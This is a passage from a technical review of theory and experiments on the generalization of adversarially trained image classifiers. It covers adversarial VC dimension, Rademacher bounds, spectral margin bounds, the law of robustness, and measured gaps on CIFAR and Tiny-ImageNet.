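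Larger networks, different attack settings and other optimizers did not help. Training converged on random labels when it started with the loss on unaltered images and shifted gradually to the loss on attacked ones, even though by the end it was minimizing the same loss as in the failed runs. The constrained set therefore already contained functions that fit the random labels, but the earlier runs had not found them.

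The same distinction explains an earlier result. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 did no better than guessing at ε = 24/255, even though training images of different classes are far enough apart that some classifier could be correct and robust on all of them at any ε below 27/255.

A smaller set of reachable functions could still help generalization, but there is little evidence that it does. Dong and colleagues note that the two methods perform similarly on true labels, even though only one of them can memorize random labels from the start. When only some labels were random, the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the share of random labels, as long as training converged. Standard adversarial training failed to converge only when that share was high, as at 80%.

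Dong and colleagues also checked whether measures computed from the trained network do better than the constraint itself. They tried the product of the layers' spectral norms and the sum of the layers' ℓ1 norms, both divided by the output margin, as well as the curvature of the loss around the inputs. By these measures, networks trained on random labels could look simpler than those trained on true labels. The flatness of the loss when the weights change was more reliable.

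*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and that this depends heavily on the amount of training data. It mainly uses networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, whose robustness one can certify without relying on an attack.

### When the robust loss class is richer

The discussion so far covers the constrained set and the part of it that training reaches. Bounding error under attack requires the robust loss class, whose complexity can rise.

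*PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) defines the adversarial VC dimension as the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which a hypothesis class can produce every pattern of right and wrong under attack. A hypothesis is wrong on an example under attack if it gives the wrong label anywhere in the ball around that example.

They give an example in which the ordinary VC dimension is 1 and the adversarial one is as large as one likes. The inputs are points with whole-number coordinates, and each hypothesis predicts +1 at a single point and −1 everywhere else. No hypothesis can label two points +1, so the VC dimension is 1. Now let the attacker change each coordinate by up to 1, and take two examples in the plane, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both with true label −1. The four hypotheses whose special point is (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1)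 behave as follows:

| Special point | Wrong at (−1, 1) under attack? | Wrong at (1, −1) under attack? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | yes |
| (0, 1) | yes | no |
| (1, 0) | no | yes |
| (1, 1) | no | no |

All four patterns occur, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least 2. The same construction in d dimensions gives at least d. The attacker makes the class richer because one special point can now cause errors on many examples at once, in any combination.

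Cullina and colleagues prove that linear classifiers have an adversarial VC dimension of d + 1 for every ℓp ball, the same as without an attacker. The linear bound of R²/γ² does fall as the margin grows, but it counts only planes that cut through none of the balls. The robust loss class also includes planes that cut through balls, and it counts the examples in those balls as errors. To see why ε doesn't change the dimension, suppose all the examples have label +1. A linear classifier is robustly correct on those that lie more than ε beyond its boundary, so if we shift the boundary by ε, the patterns of right and wrong are the ordinary labellings by a plane. This holds even when all the inputs lie close together.

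Montasser and colleagues show that a richer robust loss class can prevent learning. They take m points whose balls do not overlap and create one hypothesis for each subset of the points. Each hypothesis predicts −1 at one point inside the ball of each member of its subset, and +1 everywhere else. No two hypotheses share any of these −1 points, so the hypothesis class has VC dimension at most 1. All the hypotheses predict +1 on the original m points, but an attacker who moves those points to the −1 points can produce every pattern of errors, so the robust loss class has VC dimension at least m.

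They use constructions of this kind to build a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learning rule can learn robustly. A proper rule must return a member of the class, as adversarial training does. For any such rule and sample size, there is a distribution on which some hypothesis in the class has no robust error, yet with probability at least 1/7 the rule returns one whose robust error exceeds 1/8.

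Learning rules that may return a function from outside the class can always succeed if the class has finite VC dimension, although the number of examples they need may grow exponentially with that dimension. The method of Montasser and colleagues trains many hypotheses on small subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. Voting helps in the construction with private points because at most one of any three different hypotheses predicts −1 at a given point, so the vote is +1 everywhere and the attacker cannot change it.

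These classes are artificial, but they rule out a general theorem that a simple hypothesis class stays simple under attack. Montasser and colleagues also construct a class that cannot freely label even one whole ball, yet no learning rule can learn it robustly. A tiny constrained set therefore does not guarantee a small robust gap.

### Rademacher complexity under attack

The VC dimension ignores the size of the scores, while Rademacher complexity takes it into account and gives a less reassuring answer for linear classifiers. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, studied linear classifiers without a constant term whose weights have ℓp norm at most W, under ℓ∞ attacks. With R for the ordinary complexity on n examples and R̃ for the complexity under attack, they prove

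max( R, c ε W d^(1/q) / √n ) ≤ R̃ ≤ R + ε W d^(1/q) / √n

where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The complexity under attack is therefore never lower than the ordinary one. The extra term comes from the attacker's ability to lower every score by ε‖w‖₁. That amount depends on w, which gives the class one more way to match coin tosses, and d^(1/q)W is the largest ℓ1 norm that the limit W permits.

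With an ℓ2 limit on the weights, the extra term grows like √d. For CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, it is at most 0.008W. This is small compared with the ordinary complexity, which can reach 0.124W for centred images with an ℓ2 length of 27.7. With an ℓ1 limit, the extra term does not depend on d.

This theorem is compatible with the benefit of margins because it holds W fixed, while a margin constraint lowers W. Suppose a linear classifier has an ℓ∞ margin of at least γ at every training example, and we rescale it so that its smallest output score on the correct side is 1. Then ‖w‖₁ is at most 1/γ, so the constraint lowers W in the ℓ1 norm, for which the dimension term vanishes. With γ = 8/255, W is about 32. For 50,000 images with values between −0.5 and 0.5, a standard estimate puts the ordinary complexity at no more than 0.30, and the attack adds less than 0.005. The resulting bound on the gap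 is roughly 0.6, which is below 1, unlike the covering bounds, but still worse than guessing for two equally common classes.

For ReLU networks with a limit r on the product of the layers' largest stretching factors, Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity under attack is at least a constant times r ε √(d/n), plus a term for the size of the inputs. They compare this with a known bound for ordinary training that grows only logarithmically with dimension, but the comparison is inexact because the known bound also assumes a limit on a second norm of each weight matrix. In their MNIST experiments, an ℓ1 penalty reduced the robust generalization error of linear classifiers, and the robust gap widened as the input dimension grew.

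Upper bounds for networks are harder to derive because nobody can compute the worst loss over a ball exactly. Yin and colleagues replaced it with a larger substitute loss that can be computed for networks with one hidden layer, and *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) directly bounded the complexity of such networks under attack. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that a bound on a substitute loss cannot bound the robust gap. Such a bound can still limit robust test error, because the substitute is never smaller than the true worst loss, but the limit depends on the substitute loss on the training data, which may be much higher than the robust training error.

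## Bounds that weigh margin against smoothness and model size

A flexible classifier can keep every ε-ball on the correct side of its decision boundary and still fit arbitrary labels, because the boundary can bend differently around each ball. To do this, its scores have to change quickly between balls with different labels, and the network needs enough weights to describe the bends. Several bounds weigh the margin against smoothness, model size, or both, instead of counting cells in input space. Premise 3 is most likely to lead to a useful number through these bounds.

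### Output margin divided by spectral complexity

Rescaling a classifier's scores changes its output margins but not its predictions, so a sensible bound cannot depend on the output margin alone. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) divides the margin by a quantity R, called the spectral complexity. The main factor in R is the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms, where a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For ReLU networks, this product is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The other factor in R grows with the number and size of the layers.

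Let B be the root-mean-square length of the n training inputs. With high probability, for every network and every γ > 0 at once,

test error ≤ (share of training examples with output margin at most γ) + B R / (γ√n)

up to constants, logarithms and a small term for the failure probability. Multiplying the scores by ten multiplies both γ and R by ten, so the bound stays the same.

The product of spectral norms appears in the bound because the proof replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list and counts the combinations. Each later layer can multiply the resulting error by up to its spectral norm, so larger norms in those layers require a finer list.

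Dividing the output margin by the product of spectral norms also gives, up to a factor of √2, the radius within which Tsuzuku and colleagues guarantee that an example's prediction does not change. A larger guaranteed radius therefore tightens the bound, but this radius can be far smaller than the instance-space margin. Adversarial training can move the decision boundary away from the data without enlarging the guaranteed radius, especially since it tends to shrink the output margins.

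For example, the bound is loose for a network with four hidden layers of 1,000 units and ten outputs, in which all the singular values of every weight matrix are 1. The product of spectral norms is then 1, and R is about 8,100. On inputs of length B, the output margin is at most 1.41B. With 50,000 examples, the second term is therefore at least 8,100 / (1.41 × 224), or about 26, before constants and logarithms.

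Bartlett and colleagues used the bound to compare networks rather than for its numerical value, and it worked better for this purpose. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, once with true labels and once with random ones. The output margins looked alike, but when divided by spectral complexity, those of the random-label network were clearly smaller. The Lipschitz limit also kept growing during training after the generalization gap had levelled off, and dividing it by the margin removed that growth.

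The comparison is less reliable after adversarial training, as Dong and colleagues found when they tried a similar ratio on networks that had memorized random labels.

### A margin that counts every layer

Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, avoid the product over layers by defining the margin in terms of simultaneous perturbations to all layers. An attacker adds a perturbation δᵢ to the output of each layer i, scaled by the norm of that layer's input. The all-layer margin m of an example is the smallest √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) that makes the network misclassify it, or zero if the network already does.

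For networks with zero training error, they prove that the test error is at most of the order of

(C₁ + C₂ + …) / √n × √(average of 1/m² over the training examples)

times a factor of log² n, plus a small term. Cᵢ measures the complexity of layer i. The complexities add up because replacing a layer with a slightly different one has the same effect as a perturbation at that layer. The all-layer margin can therefore change by no more than the size of the replacement, and no later layer amplifies it.

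Smoothness now affects the bound through m. If the later layers strongly amplify changes near an example, a small perturbation can flip the label, so m is small. The bound depends on this local behaviour instead of a worst case over the whole input space.

An example x close to the decision boundary has a small all-layer margin m. Suppose a step of length r from x crosses the boundary. The step changes the first layer's output by at most s₁r, where s₁ is that layer's spectral norm. An attacker can make the same change at that layer directly, so m is at most s₁r/‖x‖. But a network that is robust within the ε-ball can still have a small m, because its hidden layers may be fragile to changes that no nearby input can produce.

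Wei and Ma also bound the robust test error of networks that correctly classify every point in the ball of radius ε around each training example. They replace the all-layer margin m with its smallest value over that ball. This value cannot exceed m at the centre, so for a fixed network a larger ε cannot lower the bound. Requiring robustness can improve the bound only if it leads training to networks with larger all-layer margins.

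They used this idea to build a training method that perturbs the hidden layers in the direction that increases the loss. For a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10, clean error fell from 3.82% to 3.00%, and from 8.17% to 6.01% when 20% of the training labels were random. When they added the same perturbations to adversarial training at ε = 8/255, error under a 50-step attack fell from 45.47% to 42.38%. These are the best validation errors from single runs, so they are somewhat optimistic. The results also concern perturbations to hidden layers, where Szegedy and colleagues saw their gain in 2013.

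### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, weigh smoothness against the number of weights, p. They assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function that changes slowly has nearly the same value at almost all inputs. Formally, for every function f with Lipschitz constant L,

P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−d t² / (2cL²))

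where d is the dimension and c is a constant that depends on the distribution. Points drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere of radius 1 are an example. A single coordinate has Lipschitz constant 1 and can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but in 3,072 dimensions its typical size is only 0.018.

They consider regression with labels between −1 and 1 that contain noise, so that the input does not fully determine the label. Let σ² be the variance of the noise. If a model's mean squared training error is below σ² by some amount e, the model must have fitted part of the noise. They prove that, with high probability, every such model in the class has

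Lipschitz constant ≥ (e/σ) √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithms.

The proof is easiest to follow for labels that are random, +1 or −1, and a model that fits them exactly:

1. Fix a function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. Its values cluster around their average. If the average is zero or less, values of +1 are rare, with a probability of roughly exp(−d/L²). If the average is positive, values of −1 are equally rare.
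2. About half of the n examples have the label that the function rarely produces. The probability that it fits all of them is therefore roughly exp(−nd/L²).
3. A class with p weights contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions. The probability that any of those with Lipschitz constant L fits the data is at most e^p × exp(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L².

A smooth fit, with L around 1, therefore takes about nd weights, although n weights are enough if the fit need not be smooth. About nd numbers are also sufficient, since one can fit any labels smoothly by placing a bump of height yᵢ at each training input xᵢ. This takes n(d + 1) numbers, d for each centre and one for each label, which amounts to storing the training set. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which can robustly fit any labels on well-separated inputs, also stores the training set.

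For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, so √(nd/p) is about 3.9 for a network with p = 10 million parameters. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are about 1.4 apart, so any function that fits both labels needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4. The 10-million-parameter network needs one nearly three times as large.

Bubeck and Sellke note that their result is also a generalization bound. If p is well below nd, the smooth functions that p weights can express cannot fit noise, regardless of the training algorithm. A smoothness requirement therefore provably lowers effective complexity, which the regularization argument depends on.

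### What the law assumes

The law applies only to models that fit label noise. It does not limit smooth fits if the labels contain no noise or if training stops when the error reaches the noise level. Few CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, so Bubeck and Sellke tentatively treat the noise level σ² as the part of the problem that good models get wrong. They then compare the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts 1 to 10 million weights. They call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured robust test accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, while the law concerns training error and the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant.

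The isoperimetry assumption matters even more. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops it for inputs in a bounded region, and the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant is then about √(n/p), without the factor d. For n = 50,000 examples and p = 10 million weights, this limit is 0.07, which is too low to be a useful constraint.

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) shows that the full law still holds under a weaker assumption that allows extreme values to be more common, as in the Laplace distribution, but only for networks of limited size. For a network with p weights trained on n examples, a quantity that is at least 3.9p must not exceed 61n, so with 50,000 examples the network can have at most about 790,000 weights. Peter proves a weaker law for larger networks and constructs distributions for which the full law fails for very large ones. Under this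 assumption, the full law is therefore not guaranteed for networks of the size that engineers train.

### Replacing smooth scores with class stability

The law concerns the Lipschitz constant of a score, but a classifier outputs labels, which jump at the decision boundary. von Berg and colleagues therefore replace the Lipschitz constant with class stability S, the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the boundary. For two classes, they consider a finite set F of classifiers whose class stability is at least S, with ln|F| ≥ n. If the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the Rademacher complexity of F is at most a constant times the largest of

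- 1/√n
- (√c / S) √(ln|F| / (nd))
- 2 exp(−dS² / (8c))

This form assumes that the input space is connected and that the region labelled +1 includes its boundary. Without these conditions, the middle term is larger by a factor of √(ln|F|/n). For the error rate, the generalization gap is at most the Rademacher complexity plus a small term for the failure probability.

The proof uses the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other, and has a Lipschitz constant of 1 however winding the boundary is. Near the boundary, von Berg and colleagues replace the jump from −1 to +1 with a ramp that spans distances up to S/2 on each side. The resulting function has Lipschitz constant 2/S, so isoperimetry limits how well it can match random labels, which gives the middle term. The last term covers the inputs on the ramp, where the smoothed function differs from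 the classifier. These inputs are rare because the distance to the boundary changes slowly and so stays close to its average S. The bound can therefore use the average margin, while other bounds depend on the smallest one.

The law for classifiers follows by reading the bound backwards. Suppose every classifier in F has a test error of at least R*, and one of them has a training error of R* − e. It must then have fitted noise, and its class stability is below the larger of

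(3K/e) √(c ln|F| / (nd)) and √((8c/d) ln(6K/e))

where K is a constant. Since ln|F| is roughly p, a network with only about n weights can fit noise only if S is of the order of 1/√d, which means that typical inputs lie very close to the boundary. von Berg and colleagues conclude that fitting the data with high stability takes about nd weights.

These bounds need isoperimetry because a function with values between −1 and 1 already concentrates to some extent, whatever its Lipschitz constant L. Smoothness helps only if it makes the function concentrate faster, which under isoperimetry happens when L is below √(d/c). Without such an assumption, the inputs could be isolated points far apart, and a classifier could give them arbitrary labels with a wide margin.

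### The bound for a network with 10 million weights

With n = 50,000, d = 3,072 and p = 10 million,

√(p/(nd)) = √(10,000,000 / 153,600,000) ≈ 0.26

if we ignore constants and take c = 1. The usual bound for a finite class, √(p/n), is about 14, so the factor d lowers it by a factor of 55. The complexity is then about 0.26/S, and the bound on the gap is below 1 only if S is above 0.26.

Three details make this less encouraging. First, networks with 32-bit weights form a finite class, but ln|F| is then up to 22p, which raises 0.26 to as much as 1.2. Second, von Berg and colleagues suggest that the relevant dimension may be the intrinsic one. If that is 26, which is the higher estimate for CIFAR-10, then 0.26 becomes 2.8. Third, S depends on units, because c is near 1 only if the inputs have a length of about 1. If we shrink the cube of possible CIFAR-10 images so that its corners are at distance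 1 from its centre, S = 0.26 corresponds to an average ℓ2 margin of 7 with pixel values on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The largest ℓ2 perturbations that Ding and colleagues used in training had length 3.

Isoperimetry also limits S, however the network is trained. It applies to the signed distance, which is therefore nearly the same at almost all inputs. The signed distance is positive for one label and negative for the other, so if the classifier gives each label to half of the inputs, the signed distance must be close to zero nearly everywhere. The isoperimetry inequality then implies that S is at most about 3.5√(c/d), which is 0.063 in 3,072 dimensions with c = 1. Substituting this limit into the bound cancels d and makes the middle term at least √(p/n)/3.5, or about 4 for this network. The last term is at least 0.43 for a network of any size.

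The bound therefore cannot be useful for a balanced classifier if all the inputs come from a single isoperimetric distribution. Adding weights does not help, because the limit on S does not depend on p. von Berg and colleagues mention that their results extend to mixtures of such distributions, where the factor d can make the bound useful. If the inputs form a few separate clusters and the classifier gives each cluster one label, S can be as large as the distances between clusters allow. At S = 0.5, the middle term would be about 0.5. The theorem does not address whether photographs form such clusters, which is an empirical question.

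### Scores that are too close to zero

The theorem covers finite classes, but weights are usually treated as real numbers. Bubeck and Sellke therefore lay a fine grid over the possible weights and replace each function with the one at the nearest grid point. This works for scores because a small change in the weights changes the scores only a little, but the same change can flip a label.

von Berg and colleagues give the example of the score w·tanh(x), where w is the only weight and x is a number. The classifiers with w = 0.01 and w = −0.01 have almost the same weight and almost the same scores, but they give opposite labels to every input except zero. Both have their decision boundary at zero, so their class stability is the same. High class stability therefore does not make neighbouring points on the grid interchangeable.

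Their remedy is to require scores that stay away from zero. For two classes, the co-stability of a score g is the average of |g(x)|, and the normalized co-stability divides this by the Lipschitz constant of g. The normalized co-stability never exceeds class stability, because |g(x)| divided by the Lipschitz constant never exceeds the instance-space margin at x.

For infinite classes, S in the bound becomes S*/L, where S* is the smallest co-stability in the class and L is the largest Lipschitz constant. The middle term gains a logarithmic factor for the size of the grid, and a further term accounts for the grid's spacing. In the tanh example, every nonzero w has the same normalized co-stability, but the co-stability itself goes to zero with w, so the requirement on S* excludes the problematic weights. Like the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, this one depends on the margin relative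 to smoothness, but it uses an average margin and the Lipschitz constant itself instead of a product over layers.

### Stability and width in trained networks

von Berg and colleagues tested whether stability grows with network size. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and between 128 and 2,048 units per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All had to reach at least 99% training accuracy. To estimate class stability, they ran several ℓ2 attacks on test images and recorded the smallest perturbation that changed the label.

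In the eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10, class stability, normalized co-stability and test accuracy all rose with width and then levelled off. Weight norms did not follow this pattern. Stability also rose with width in convolutional networks and in MNIST networks whose units jump between two values. Theorems about smooth scores do not apply to these MNIST networks.

These results are consistent with the law but test it only weakly. The law sets an upper limit on the stability of networks that fit noise. This limit rises with p, but a network need not come near it. Wider networks were both more stable and more accurate, so width could be the cause of both. The stability values that von Berg and colleagues describe as conservative lower limits are lower limits only for the images on which every attack failed. When an attack succeeds, the perturbation it finds may be longer than the shortest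 one that would succeed.

The fully connected networks reached at least 99% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but only about 50% on the test images, so a valid bound must allow a gap of about 49 points for these networks. They were not trained adversarially, so the experiment does not show what happens when a robustness requirement raises S in a network of fixed size.

In a separate test on Gaussian data, stability grew with width and then levelled off when the data were concentrated enough for c to stay moderate. When the data were more spread out, stability fell again in the widest networks.

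### Fewer functions, more weights

According to the regularization argument, robustness shrinks the set of functions a network can learn, while the law of robustness is usually summarized as "robust models must be large". Both come from the condition p ≥ nd/L², but they hold different things fixed. For a fixed number of weights p, a limit on L removes functions. If p is well below nd/L², the limit removes every function that fits the noise, so training error stays near the noise level. If we instead require the network to fit the noisy labels smoothly, it needs more weights. Once it has enough, the limit on L no longer prevents it from memorizing the labels.

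This also means that an engineer who enlarges a network until its robust training error reaches zero may lose the regularization. The random-label experiments of Dong and colleagues are consistent with this.

Results on exact robust fitting lead to similar counts. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that any class able to robustly fit arbitrary labels on every well-separated set of n inputs has VC dimension at least of order nd, while some networks with about n weights can fit n labels at the points themselves. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that about nd weights, up to logarithms, are enough for a ReLU network to keep the correct label throughout the balls around n separated points, and that at least about √(nd) are necessary. The square root makes sense because VC dimension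 can grow with depth as well as with the number of weights, so a very deep network might reach a VC dimension of nd with far fewer than nd weights.

| Task | Weights needed, ignoring constants and logarithms | For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit n labels at the points | n is enough | 50,000 |
| Keep the correct label in balls around n separated points | between √(nd) and nd | 12,400 to 154 million |
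| Fit noisy labels with a Lipschitz constant near 1 | nd | 154 million |
| Reach low robust test error on the hardest separated data | exponential in d | out of reach |

The last row gives a separate result by Li and colleagues, who prove that for some distributions a network needs exponentially many weights to achieve low robust test error, even if a plane separates the two classes and the perturbation is arbitrarily small. In these cases the points of the two classes are far apart, but every separating plane passes close to many of them, since otherwise a linear classifier with d + 1 weights would be robust. Ordinary test error can be low on the same data. A network of moderate size can therefore have zero robust training error but a large robust gap.

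If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the required number of weights grows exponentially with k instead of d. Using e^k as a rough estimate, a network would need about 440,000 weights for k = 13 and 200 billion for k = 26. The theorem is therefore not enough to determine whether practical networks are large enough for photographs.

Smoothness prevents attacks from turning a simple hypothesis class into a very rich one. Montasser and colleagues built simple classes that do become very rich under attack, but the hypotheses in them change label at isolated points. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) considers all functions with values between −1 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most L. For each input, the worst squared loss in the ball occurs at the function's highest or lowest value in that ball. These highest and lowest values are also functions of the input with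 Lipschitz constant at most L, so the attack at most doubles the Rademacher complexity of the loss class. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) also bounds the extra complexity under attack by how fast the loss can grow, and its bound does not depend on the network's width or depth.

Doubling the complexity is harmless only if it was small to begin with, and the class of all such functions is very large. From this class, More and colleagues recover only that a function that fits noise must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d). With 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 2.3 in 13 dimensions and 1.004 in 3,072.

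A smooth fit to noise also guarantees a robust gap. If a function has Lipschitz constant L and clean training loss T, its robust training loss at radius ε is at most (√T + Lε)². Its robust test loss is at least the noise variance σ², because no function can predict the noise in new labels. With σ² = 0.25, a perfect fit to the training data, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the robust training loss is at most 0.01 and the robust gap is at least 0.24.

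## What adversarial training does to the generalization gap

Premise 4 is that adversarial training narrows the generalization gap of real networks. The evidence for this depends on which gap one measures. On unaltered images, the gap in loss usually narrows as ε grows, while the gap in accuracy narrows on some datasets and widens on others. On adversarially perturbed images, the gap in accuracy can reach about 50 percentage points.

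### The experiments of 2020

Wen and colleagues trained networks against a ten-step projected gradient descent attack with ℓ∞ limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. They used residual networks with 56 and 110 layers (ResNet-56 and ResNet-110) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images but 100 classes. They also trained a wide 50-layer network on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. Only the Tiny-ImageNet results include ordinary training, listed here as ε = 0:

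| ε (in units of 1/255) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | Training loss | Test loss | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.12% | 63.43% | 15.69 | 0.874 | 1.561 | 0.687 |
| 4 | 73.71% | 62.09% | 11.62 | 1.080 | 1.637 | 0.557 |
| 8 | 66.17% | 61.09% | 5.08 | 1.384 | 1.689 | 0.305 |
| 16 | 60.73% | 57.36% | 3.37 | 1.641 | 1.806 | 0.165 |

This is the clearest support for premise 4, since both gaps shrink at every step. They shrink because the network fits its training images less well. Between ε = 0 and ε = 16/255, training accuracy fell by 18.4 points. The network also became worse on new images, with test accuracy falling by 6.1 points and test loss rising.

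The CIFAR results compare only weaker with stronger adversarial training. Each cell gives the value at ε = 4/255 and then at 16/255:

| Dataset and network | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 88.86% → 84.89% | 10.65 → 11.08 | 0.669 → 0.545 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 89.20% → 85.02% | 10.75 → 13.40 | 0.823 → 0.685 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 61.31% → 59.43% | 27.42 → 22.74 | 1.706 → 1.408 |
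| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 61.48% → 59.56% | 35.43 → 31.34 | 2.547 → 2.045 |

The loss gap narrowed in all four cases, but on CIFAR-10 the accuracy gap widened. For ResNet-56, the change of 0.43 points could be due to chance, because an accuracy of 85% measured on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The change of 2.65 points for ResNet-110 is too large to be explained by this sampling error.

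Wen and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the size of the network relative to the task. Two training images are unlikely to lie in the same ball, so a network that can fit every CIFAR-10 training image can also fit slightly altered copies of them. They conclude that adversarial training does not make a network less able to fit arbitrary labels. This agrees with the random-label experiments of Dong and colleagues, but it casts doubt on the drawing in which the balls rule out hypotheses.

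### Why the loss gap and the accuracy gap disagree

The networks were trained with the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss on a correct prediction is 0.001 if p = 0.999 and 0.105 if p = 0.9. The loss on a mistake is 6.9 if p = 0.001 but only 1.6 if p = 0.2. Less confident predictions therefore increase the loss on correct answers and reduce it on mistakes.

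In the networks of Wen and colleagues, output margins crowded around zero at larger ε on both training and test images. ResNet-56 classified nearly all the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, so its lower confidence raised the training loss from 0.014 to 0.105. On the test images, its error rate rose from 11.1% to 15.1%, but the additional mistakes added little loss, and the test loss fell from 0.683 to 0.650. The gap between training and test loss therefore narrowed even though the network became less accurate on test images.

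They regard the loss gap as the more faithful measure of generalization because it takes confidence into account. But if we divide all the scores of a ten-class network by a very large number, every class gets a probability close to 1/10 and every example a loss close to ln 10, or about 2.30. The loss gap nearly disappears, while every predicted label and instance-space margin stays the same. A smaller loss gap is therefore weak evidence that the constraint has removed ways of labelling the data.

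### Even singular values and capped spectral norms

Wen and colleagues trace the loss of confidence to the singular values of the weight matrices, the factors by which a layer stretches changes in different directions. They compared ResNet-56 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255 and 16/255. In most layers, the singular values were more even at the larger ε. Their standard deviations fell by a total of 4.75 across those layers and rose by 0.44 across the others.

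In their account, a layer with even singular values cannot greatly amplify either the direction an attacker chooses or the directions that separate the classes. The scores of different images therefore move closer together, and some test images cross the decision boundary. They conjecture that the network smooths out both adversarial changes and differences between classes because it cannot distinguish them.

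The CIFAR-100 evidence is harder to interpret. The paper again gives 0.44 as the total increase, with an average of 0.11 per layer, which would mean only four layers increased. The decreases account for about 39 more, leaving out roughly a dozen layers, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Having similar singular values is also not enough to explain low confidence, since a matrix whose singular values are all 10 multiplies every difference by ten.

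A further experiment controlled the size of the singular values directly. After each pass through the data, Wen and colleagues rescaled the weights of a ResNet-56 so that no layer's spectral norm exceeded a cap. The values below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255:

| Cap on each spectral norm | Accuracy gap (points) | Loss gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.65, 10.94, 11.08 | 0.669, 0.606, 0.545 | 88.86%, 87.51%, 84.89% |
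| 3 | 9.63, 10.44, 10.51 | 0.596, 0.541, 0.470 | 90.02%, 88.07%, 85.43% |
| 1 | 6.44, 5.51, 4.76 | 0.224, 0.194, 0.168 | 90.47%, 88.87%, 85.82% |

With a cap of 1, both gaps narrowed as ε grew. Wen and colleagues conclude that the regularizing effect of adversarial training shows up in the accuracy gap once another regularizer prevents overfitting. The cap itself narrowed the accuracy gap more than raising ε did. At ε = 4/255, the cap cut the gap by 4.2 points and raised test accuracy by 1.6 points. Raising ε to 16/255 under the cap cut the gap by a further 1.7 points but lowered test accuracy by 4.7 points. This fits the bounds that include a tradeoff between margin and smoothness.

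*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* also recommends capping spectral norms, but for the opposite reason. It attributes much of the performance that networks lose in adversarial training to worse generalization, which the cap is meant to correct.

### Smaller margins with a smaller gap

A plain reading of Wen and colleagues' theorem suggests that networks with smaller output margins should have larger generalization gaps, but their experiments showed the opposite.

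Wen and colleagues reply that the theorem bounds the worst case, whereas the experiments measure the average gap, for which no formula is available. This is a sound defence of the theorem, since a small gap cannot contradict an upper bound. But it means the theorem does not help explain why the gap narrowed. That explanation relies on the networks' measured confidence instead.

The comparison is also indirect because the theorem concerns the ramp loss and the smallest margin, while the experiments use cross-entropy and the whole distribution of margins. Wen and colleagues also did not divide the output margins by a measure of the network's smoothness, so the margins may have shrunk in absolute terms but grown relative to the Lipschitz constant.

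### How robust these networks were

The theorems assume exact robustness, so it matters how close the trained networks came to it. Wen and colleagues tested the networks with a ten-step attack at 8/255, counting only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 still classified 65.92%, 65.24% and 72.16% of these images correctly for the three training strengths. Robust accuracy is usually measured over all test images, so we multiply these figures by clean accuracy to get about 58.6%, 57.1% and 61.3%.

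A stronger attack would probably have lowered even these figures, since the network trained on perturbations of at most 4/255 withstood the 8/255 attack slightly better than the one trained at 8/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same conversion gives about 30% for the most strongly trained network, so the constraint failed on most test images.

### Why robustness can need more data

The gaps discussed so far were measured on unaltered images, but adversarial training minimizes the loss under attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured the generalization gap under attack in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their wide residual network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost completely under attack, but its robust test accuracy was 47%, a gap of about 50 points. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so it failed to generalize mainly under attack. On MNIST, the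 robust gap was small and robust accuracy was around 90%.

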